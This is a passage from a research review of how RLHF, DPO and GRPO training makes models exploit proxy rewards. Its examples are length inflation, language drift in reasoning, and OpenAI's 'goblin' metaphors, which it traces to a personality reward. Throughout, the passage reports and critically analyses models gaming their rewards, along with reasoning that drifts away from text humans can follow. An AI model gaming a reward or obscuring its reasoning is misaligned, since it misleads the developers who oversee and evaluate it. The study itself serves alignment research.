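| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Training with a reward based only on length worked nearly as well as training with one learned from thousands of preference judgments. The simulated annotators seem to have judged more than length, since on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers from the untrained model was longer than the length-trained model's answer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this difference. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the reference model and so incurs a large penalty, while fuller description reaches the target length with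 a smaller one. The weaker results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD are consistent with this hypothesis.

These runs also show what happens when a proxy peaks in the middle of the range. With the KL penalty, mean length on WebGPT and RLCD settled between the starting length and the target, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Without the penalty, it landed close to the target on WebGPT and Stack. These are cases of directional drift without a boundary solution, although the Stack target was so near the cap that the result is hard to distinguish from a boundary solution. The RLCD run without a penalty reached 163 tokens, although the reward peaked at 120. Maximizing that reward would not produce this overshoot, but the cap was higher in testing than in training, which may explain some of it.

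The learned reward on WebGPT had no such peak at lengths the model could reach. Training on it produced answers almost twice as long as training on the length-only reward did, and their preference rate was two percentage points higher.

### Seven attempts to stop the growth

If length was the easiest source of reward, blocking that source should either push training towards other improvements or stall it. Singhal and colleagues made four changes to the reinforcement-learning step. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards by their running average and spread, replaced overlong answers in each batch with other answers, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The length penalty was steep enough that doubling an answer from the usual starting length took a full standard deviation off its reward.

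They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first balanced the data by removing pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. The second added pairs that compared an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The third kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. Each entry in the table below gives mean length and win rate against ordinary PPO, so a win rate under 50% is worse than ordinary PPO.

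| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers replaced | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Balanced pairs | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
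| Only uncertain pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Every change to the reinforcement-learning step that worked at all still left answers longer than at the start. In four of the twelve runs, the reward never rose. But on WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the growth in answer length from 130 tokens to 28, and annotators were almost indifferent between the models trained with and without rescaling, so most of the extra length there had added very little that they valued.

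These runs come close to testing Yudkowsky's claim that forbidding one extreme moves the maximum to another. The bucket analysis gave a similar split after each of these changes, so length remained the main source of reward and nothing replaced it. When the researchers discouraged length strongly enough, training usually stalled. But they tracked only length and reward, so they could have missed a new habit in tone or format.

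Balancing Stack's preference pairs had a different effect. The trained model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the annotators preferred it to ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The same algorithm that had filled the cap now shortened answers because the reward had changed. The version with mismatched pairs also filled the cap, at 256 tokens, and won 58%. The two models did about equally well even though their answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, so on Stack the annotators can't have been following length alone.

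### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The datasets favour longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, the dataset that favoured length least.

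A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when its training data only slightly favours longer answers. If the model could learn only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule would have it score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher. That difference is small, but with nothing else affecting the scores, they would follow length almost perfectly. A high correlation can therefore mean that the reward model has learned little besides length. The WebGPT reward model fits this description, since it picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Reinforcement learning then exploits any consistent difference in scores, even a small one.

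Singhal and colleagues found more direct evidence by tracking individual pairs of answers through five passes of reward-model training. For each pair, they recorded the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Most of these differences stayed near zero, which means that the reward model never learned to separate the two answers clearly. When it did score one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not people had preferred it. Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features", because they survive when training compresses many kinds of judgment into a single score.

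Removing the length bias from the data does not always remove it from the reward model. After balancing, the correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.1 on Stack and WebGPT, but on RLCD it only dropped from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also made the reward model less accurate. On WebGPT it chose the preferred answer in 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance. A larger reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the original, so model size alone doesn't seem to explain the shortage of learnable signal.

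### Summaries with and without a KL penalty

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from training 7-billion-parameter chat models on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With one starting model, average response length rose from 513 to 689, probably in characters, since the cap was 512 tokens. The researchers then trained a second, smaller reward model alongside the main one to absorb the bias towards length, and discarded it before reinforcement learning. This reduced the average to 586, still above the starting level.

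Shen and colleagues' most telling result concerns summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries had an average length of 51 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 220 with no KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time, although it usually favours longer text. The increase in length is expected from the formula for the optimum, because without the penalty, nothing offsets even a weak reward for length. Directional drift is clear, and there is no sign that summaries had reached a limit. The drop in judged quality suggests overoptimization, but the proxy scores of the two runs aren't reported, so half of the required evidence is missing.

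### Training directly on preference pairs

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective as RLHF and uses its exact solution in reverse. Since the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), any trained model implies a reward of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit the preference data. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

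$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry rule. The model never writes answers during training and no grader scores them, so one might expect its answers to stay about as long as those in the dataset.

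In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue pairs and on pairs of Reddit summaries. Preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while the averages for summaries were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, even though slightly longer answers had won only slightly more often there. The answers were longer still when β, which sets the penalty for departing from the original model, was smaller. Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their three datasets, and answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens, 203 to 248 and 59 to 68.

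Park and colleagues followed one dialogue run for two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising after that, but the win rate did not improve. A parallel run with a length penalty improved throughout and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that the model in the ordinary run learned to rely on length and never learned subtler features of good answers. The ordinary run shows directional drift that continued after quality stopped improving, but length was still rising at the end, so it is unclear whether it would have reached a limit.

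Park and colleagues traced the growth to the implied reward. It hardly varied with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained models wrote themselves. They conclude that the bias emerges outside the range of the training data, much as Gao and colleagues supposed for ordinary reward models. However, part of the effect is arithmetic, because an answer's implied reward is a sum over its tokens, and each token in text the trained model writes adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to score higher even if the data had contained no preference for length.

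Quality does fall in runs that move further from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two related methods on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β. As KL divergence grew, GPT-4's preference for the models' summaries rose and then fell. When β was small, the best results typically came after a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. Length was only part of the problem, since adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have steepened it.

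In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the smallest model deteriorated fastest, and length explained more of its implied reward than in the larger models. With IPO, a method related to DPO, the largest model barely deteriorated. If edge instantiation simply grew worse with capability, we would expect the opposite. But these results cannot separate the effect of a stronger optimizer from that of a better proxy, because in DPO the same network is both.

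### Growth to the cap in 2026

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 capped answers at short lengths or stopped while answers were still fairly short. The cheap-verifier study by Plesner and colleagues, from September 2026, let answers reach 5,000 tokens. It used GRPO, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The training settings listed a KL coefficient of 0.1, but the objective did not include the KL term. On PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics, Qwen3 8B trained on 225 legal or 269 financial questions for about 50 steps of 120 questions each, so each question appeared more than 20 times.

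The growth in response length described earlier, almost to the cap, happened with every grader Plesner and colleagues tried. They used seven graders for the legal questions and eight for the financial ones, from several companies and of varying accuracy. A quirk of one grader therefore cannot explain the growth, but it could be due to the rubrics, a bias the graders share, the missing KL penalty or the training algorithm.

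These runs show the clearest approach to a boundary in this group of experiments, but they don't look like successful maximization. In the financial run with GPT oss 120B as grader, the share of answers that the cap cut off rose from 9% to 96%. The model trained in that run scored 0.38 on the rubrics at the end, as judged by three stronger models, while four of the others scored 0.45 or 0.46. An answer earns no credit for what it would have covered after the cut, so a model that had found the highest score would presumably have finished its answers just inside the limit. One low score doesn't prove that the cap was the cause, but it is a reason to distinguish running into a limit from choosing it.

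The run that collapsed to one token trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on a different benchmark, the medical questions of HealthBench. Its grader, LFM2 24B, agreed with the reference judges on about half of the criteria, which is close to chance. The collapse came between steps 9 and 49, and the model's score on hard questions fell from 0.08 before training to 0.03 at the end. Yet Qwen3 8B improved from 0.16 to 0.21 with the same grader, so the reward alone did not cause the collapse. Qwen3 8B, when used as the grader, agreed with the reference judges far more often, but all three model sizes trained with it finished below their starting scores, and their answers grew little or slowly. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause.

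Plesner and colleagues also ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, and legal and financial questions can deserve long answers, so overoptimization remains untested. Even directional drift has less support here than in Singhal and colleagues' runs, because there is no comparison showing that longer answers to the same question earned higher scores. Some of the growth in length may therefore have been unrelated to what the graders rewarded.

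## Other causes of longer answers

A length increase supports edge instantiation only if it happened because the proxy rewards longer answers. Answers can also lengthen because the training algorithm favours length even when the reward doesn't, because longer answers are better, or because nothing in the reward restrains the text. Most experiments on these causes use pass/fail rewards, which can favour length only if longer answers are more often correct.

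### The division by length in GRPO

The steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers looked to many researchers like a model learning to reason at length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of such growth can come from the formula GRPO uses to turn advantages into weight changes. Leaving out a step that limits the size of each update, GRPO moves the weights in the direction

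$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The final term is the change in weights that would make token $t$ more likely.

Suppose a group holds two right answers, with advantages of 1, and two wrong ones, with advantages of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. After GRPO divides each advantage by the answer's length, each token of the short wrong answer has a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. A formula that followed expected reward would give all these tokens the same weight. Because of the division, training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. For two right answers of these lengths, the division favours the short one.

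To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by answer length. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, answers lengthened as the reward rose. Once the reward improved more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on test benchmarks substantially shorter. But it also omits the division by the spread of rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by length also doesn't explain the early growth under both algorithms.

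Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily remove it.

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think its effect in GRPO is small because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that the effect depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, wrong answers became much longer than right ones and training was unstable. With a model that already wrote long reasoning, answer lengths varied less and training was stable.

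The division can even shorten outputs. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model learned to list the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists tended to have positive advantages, so the division pushed it towards listing fewer objects. Averaging over all the tokens in a group at once is a common alternative, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this changes the balance between right and wrong answers whenever their average lengths differ.

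Other details of the algorithm can determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. With everything else unchanged, answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Nohara and colleagues found that answers got shorter when they made many small updates from each batch of answers, and longer when they made one update. A change in length under a single algorithm is therefore weak evidence of what the reward favours.

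### Growth under a constant reward

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its answers grew longer even though every answer earned −0.5, so the reward couldn't have favoured long ones.

Their explanation lies in how PPO distributes the final reward. PPO passes it back from the last token to earlier ones, shrinking it at each step by a factor $\lambda$, usually 0.95. The shares add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 times the final reward, however long the answer is. Common implementations then average over all $T$ tokens. Apart from an error term, the average loss, which training tries to reduce, is proportional to

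$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the score that PPO predicted. If $R$ is −0.5, the expression equals 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one, so longer failures have a smaller loss. If $R$ is positive, shorter successes do better.

The loss formula contains $1/T$, so the loss would have fallen during the run whatever made the answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless present its fall as direct evidence that reducing the loss drove the growth. The constant reward is more informative, because it rules out a proxy that rewards length.

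They also dispute Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of GRPO. GRPO divides by an answer's length, but a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, so the division alone does not determine which length is favored. They attribute the lengthening instead to the token that ends an answer. A negative advantage makes this token less likely, so the model learns to keep writing where its failed answers had stopped. Under both accounts, wrong answers should get longer.

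On unsolvable problems, GRPO instead shortened answers to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer in a group failed, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty affected training. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on competition problems that it solved 16% to 37.5% of the time, accuracy rose and length fell under both algorithms.

Two other experiments suggest that training on wrong answers affects length. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained only on right ones. Nohara and colleagues tried to shorten answers by training on only the eight shortest of every 16, but the answers became longer than in ordinary training, perhaps because the filter removed long wrong answers that training would otherwise have discouraged.

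The same effects can occur with graded rewards, because even a group of good answers usually includes some with negative advantages. A rubric-trained model's answers could therefore grow longer partly because of the loss function.

### When longer answers are better

If extra reasoning earns more reward under pass/fail grading because it makes answers more accurate, the designers would want it too. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers is a poor test of whether extra reasoning helps, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, one model's correct answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519.

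*Re²* (2026) controlled for difficulty by sampling 128 answers to each problem. Longer answers to the same problem were still less accurate, often because the model made an early mistake and then wrote a great deal without recovering. When a model continued from the first 20% of a wrong answer, it did much worse than when it started afresh. The length of these answers was largely a result of the early mistake, so cutting them short would not have made them right.

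Nohara and colleagues changed answer length through training, which is a better test of whether length helps. They trained three small models with no length penalty and with penalties of different strengths. On competition problems from 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the best penalty reached 24.7% accuracy at about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it reached 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens. On the harder 2025 problems, its accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

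Even where accuracy fell, some of the extra text was useful. In many of these comparisons, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was correct more often at greater lengths, while its individual attempts varied more. If accuracy on the training problems also peaked at a middle length, then the answers of the model without a penalty had grown past the length that earned the most reward, and maximizing the reward would not explain the growth beyond that point.

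*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) examined how reasoning changes when training shortens it. The share of backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The shares for checking and listing cases stayed about the same, and setting intermediate goals became slightly more common. Most of what the models lost therefore seems to have been dispensable. Results from the medical run described earlier were more mixed, since judges found the longer answers more complete but less accurate.

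A habit that helps on hard questions can spread to easy ones. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of training. Such questions have zero advantages under GRPO, so they don't directly train the model, but answers to them still grew longer. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin another round of reasoning, became more common on both hard and easy questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on hard questions changed the model's general habits. Answers also grew longer under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports similar growth on a fixed set of easy questions, while accuracy on them stayed largely stable.

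All the answers to an easy question score the same, so this spread does not come from residual training pressure, even though answers grow after they are correct.

### Text that the reward does not score

A model trained on final answers can write its reasoning in any way that leads to the right result. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that this lets the reasoning move away from normal human language. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They define language drift as

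$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. They prove that training on a correctness reward puts no upper limit on this quantity, while supervised fine-tuning does, because it ties the model to a fixed set of examples.

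"No upper limit" refers to probabilities, since the proofs assume that texts have a maximum length. A model that almost never uses ordinary phrasing can have enormous language drift in very short answers. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is partly because of how they measure drift. As a model's probability of giving the right answer approaches 1, its probability of giving the wrong answers that people sometimes write approaches 0, and that alone makes the measured drift grow towards infinity.

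The theorems show only what training allows, so Sullivan and Koller tested what happens in practice. They trained three small models on school mathematics, using five random seeds for each method. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as which answers the model samples. Three other chat models then read part of each reasoning text, without the question, and guessed the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised fine-tuning, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. Qwen showed almost no difference. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer, so less of the improvement depended on new ways of reasoning.

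Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning from different seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning than their supervised counterparts were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. The result would be similar if reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder for any reader to follow, so their inference is plausible but not secure. Their study provides little evidence about verbosity because it capped outputs at 256 tokens and excluded reward hacking.

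Repeating a training run with several seeds can help distinguish random wandering from a push toward longer answers. Wandering should lengthen answers in some runs and shorten them in others, whereas a push would lengthen them in every run. If wandering made both outcomes equally likely, the chance of answers lengthening in all of five runs would be 1 in 32. The comparison should use ratios of lengths, so that doubling and halving count as equal changes, because length can't fall below zero but has plenty of room to rise. If answers double in length in half the runs and shrink to half in the others, the average length rises by 25% even though neither direction is favoured.

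Agreement between seeds doesn't show what makes answers longer. Before training, Sullivan and Koller's three models all kept writing after they had answered, inventing new questions until they reached the length limit. They had not learned to stop, and no reward had caused this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar problem during training, in which answers grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Requiring answers to end immediately after a closing tag stopped the growth.

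### Attributing growth to the proxy

A comparison of answer lengths has to use the same questions throughout. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average length rose sharply late in training after problems the model had already solved were removed, because harder problems made up more of each batch. The length cap should also stay fixed and be generous. Answers that the cap cuts off usually fail, so a tight cap pushes the model toward shorter answers, as *PAEC* (2026) notes about its limit of 3,072 tokens. This may be one reason answers shortened in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

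Researchers can change one part of the training at a time, using several seeds for each version. A length-neutral reward scores content as before but gives no credit for length.

| Cause of growth | Different seeds | Length-neutral reward | Different loss, same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy favours length | Answers lengthen in all runs | Growth stops | Growth continues |
| Training algorithm | Answers lengthen in all runs | Growth continues | Growth stops or reverses |
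| Extra content is useful | Answers lengthen in all runs | Growth continues | Growth continues |
| Wandering | Runs disagree | Runs still disagree | Runs still disagree |

In real runs, answers will often grow longer for several reasons at once. If they grow by 900 tokens with the original reward and by 300 with the length-neutral reward, the proxy's bias toward length accounts for about 600 tokens under that algorithm. The figure may differ under another algorithm, since GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can magnify a small bias.

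It is hard to build a reward that is neutral about length but otherwise unchanged. For pass/fail tasks, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) offers a simple check, sorting the answers to each question by length and comparing accuracy in the shorter and longer halves. If the longer half is more accurate, extra length may be helping. For chat answers, researchers could pad an answer without changing its content and see whether the score rises.

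*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this kind of comparison. With ordinary GRPO, answers shrank almost to nothing. With a rubric that rewarded reasoning steps but no length penalty, they kept growing, and adding the penalty kept their length stable. The reward affected length, but the rubric may have encouraged useful steps as well as padding.

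Among the experiments in which the grader favoured length, the one using balanced preference pairs on Stack gives the strongest evidence that the proxy made answers longer, because answers became shorter when only the reward model's data changed. Plesner and colleagues' runs have no such comparison, so it is unknown how much the proxy contributed to the growth in answer length there.

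## Style habits observed in deployed models

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train chatbots, so most habits of deployed models are visible only in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception that traces one habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

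### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of creature words in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few creature words asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute frequencies, and it didn't find the increases alarming at the time.

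A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added text to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

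A prompt that asks for playfulness would produce some odd metaphors without special training, but mentions of goblins and gremlins had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

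OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain why outputs with "goblin" in them scored higher. It is still unclear whether the word itself raised the scores. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the higher scores may have been due to that. OpenAI could have tested this by deleting the word from those answers and scoring them again, but it reports neither such a test nor the size of the score difference.

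### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt.

We would expect the same proportional increase everywhere if training had made the word more likely in every context. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Adding $\delta$ to the logit of a rare word multiplies its probability by about $e^{\delta}$, whether that probability started at one in a thousand or one in a million. Raising the logit by about 1.01 increases the probability by 175%. OpenAI doesn't describe the change in terms of logits, so this is only one possible mechanism. But the same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the habit appeared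 in both even though the reward was given only with that prompt. Wu and colleagues saw a similar spread when training on hard questions also lengthened answers to easy ones.

The habit also spread through the training data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop that starts with a reward for playful answers, some of which mention goblins. Reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the model's answers during training. Some of these answers become fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them uses the word more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

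In this loop, imitation alone would not make a word more common, because a model that copies its examples perfectly uses the word as often as they do. The word becomes more common only if some step favours it, such as a reward or a preference for playful answers when developers choose the examples. If that step raised the odds of mentioning a goblin by 20% each round, a rare mention would become about 2.5 times as common after five rounds. But imitation can carry a habit from one setting to another. If answers written under the Nerdy prompt end up among ordinary examples, a model can learn the habit without being trained on that prompt.

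The evidence for the second route is weaker than for the first. OpenAI found the words in the data but doesn't report a run in which it removed only those examples, so the share of the habit that came from recycled outputs is unknown.

### Why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but it gives no separate date for these two changes. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

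Retiring the Nerdy personality could not help GPT-5.5, which never offered it. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy traffic. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a file OpenAI posted on GitHub.

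This kind of instruction works only while it is in the prompt, because it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

### The three tests applied to the goblins

The goblin habit meets the test for directional drift because the reward favoured creature words and their use rose. The link between the reward and the drift is also better documented here than in Plesner and colleagues' runs.

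The goblin mentions fail the boundary test. At a limit, every answer, or perhaps every sentence, would mention a goblin. OpenAI's percentages imply that even if Nerdy answers had averaged one mention each, other answers would have averaged roughly one per 78. Mentions were still rising with GPT-5.5, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

It is unclear whether the models were overoptimized. OpenAI hasn't published how the reward changed during training or any independent ratings of answers with and without creatures. It reports complaints, but the first were about overfamiliarity in general, and it says some people found the goblins delightful while others found them annoying.

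Edge instantiation predicts strange results at the maximum score. Goblins in a coding assistant are strange, but there is no sign that these models were anywhere near that maximum. More likely, a goblin was an easy way to make an answer look playful, much as extra length is an easy way to make one look thorough. The raccoons and pigeons don't support Yudkowsky's claim that blocking one extreme moves the maximum to another, either. OpenAI found them while tracing the goblins, and it doesn't say whether any other tic became more common after the repair.

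### Answer length across releases

No such audit exists for length, so outsiders have to work from the outputs. The research institute Epoch AI has published the mean output length of models released between mid-2023 and April 2025 on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH level 5 (hard competition problems), and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a school mathematics competition).

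On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 (June 2023) averaged 216 tokens per response, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) averaged 797. Much of the extra text may have been useful working, since accuracy rose from 31% to 67%. Reasoning modes add far more text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode raised its average from 591 tokens to about 13,000 and its accuracy from 66% to 77%.

Updates to a single model make a closer comparison. The table gives mean output in tokens, followed by accuracy.

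| Model and release | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 588, 49% | 671, 51% | 736, 6% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 589, 49% | 702, 53% | 836, 6% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 726, 48% | 791, 50% | 991, 6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 432, 47% | 493, 37% | 581, 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 421, 54% | 440, 52% | 556, 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 354, 55% | 451, 57% | 593, 8% |
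| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 591, 66% | 823, 68% | 1,436, 22% |

Between May and November 2024, GPT-4o's answers became 23%, 18% and 35% longer on the three benchmarks, while its accuracy hardly changed. This looks like verbosity drift, although the figures don't show what OpenAI rewarded between the two versions. Anthropic's models are a counterexample. From Claude 3 Opus to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers to the science questions became 18% shorter and accuracy rose by eight percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then gave longer answers than either and scored higher.

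Extra written reasoning can't explain long answers to questions that need only a word. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, in three groups: unclear messages such as a bare "help", simple factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. They paired each prompt with a minimal sufficient answer, such as "Jupiter" for the question of which planet is the largest. They then counted the characters that each of 76 models wrote beyond that minimum, excluding hidden reasoning. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups.

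GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI chat model in the test, was the tersest of all, with a score of 23 characters. GPT-4 scored 51 and GPT-5.2 scored 87. But across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and score was only 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a correlation that strong more than 10% of the time.

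The same model could be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5.2 exceeded the minimum by a median of 190 characters on unclear messages but by 21 on code. On factual questions, GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model, at 8.5 characters. These differences suggest separate habits, such as guessing what an unclear message means instead of asking, more than they suggest a general push towards length. Borisov and colleagues think training on human preferences is a likely cause, but they had no access to any model's reward. None of these scores is close to a limit, since 190 characters is about two or three sentences.

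### Rankings with and without a correction for style

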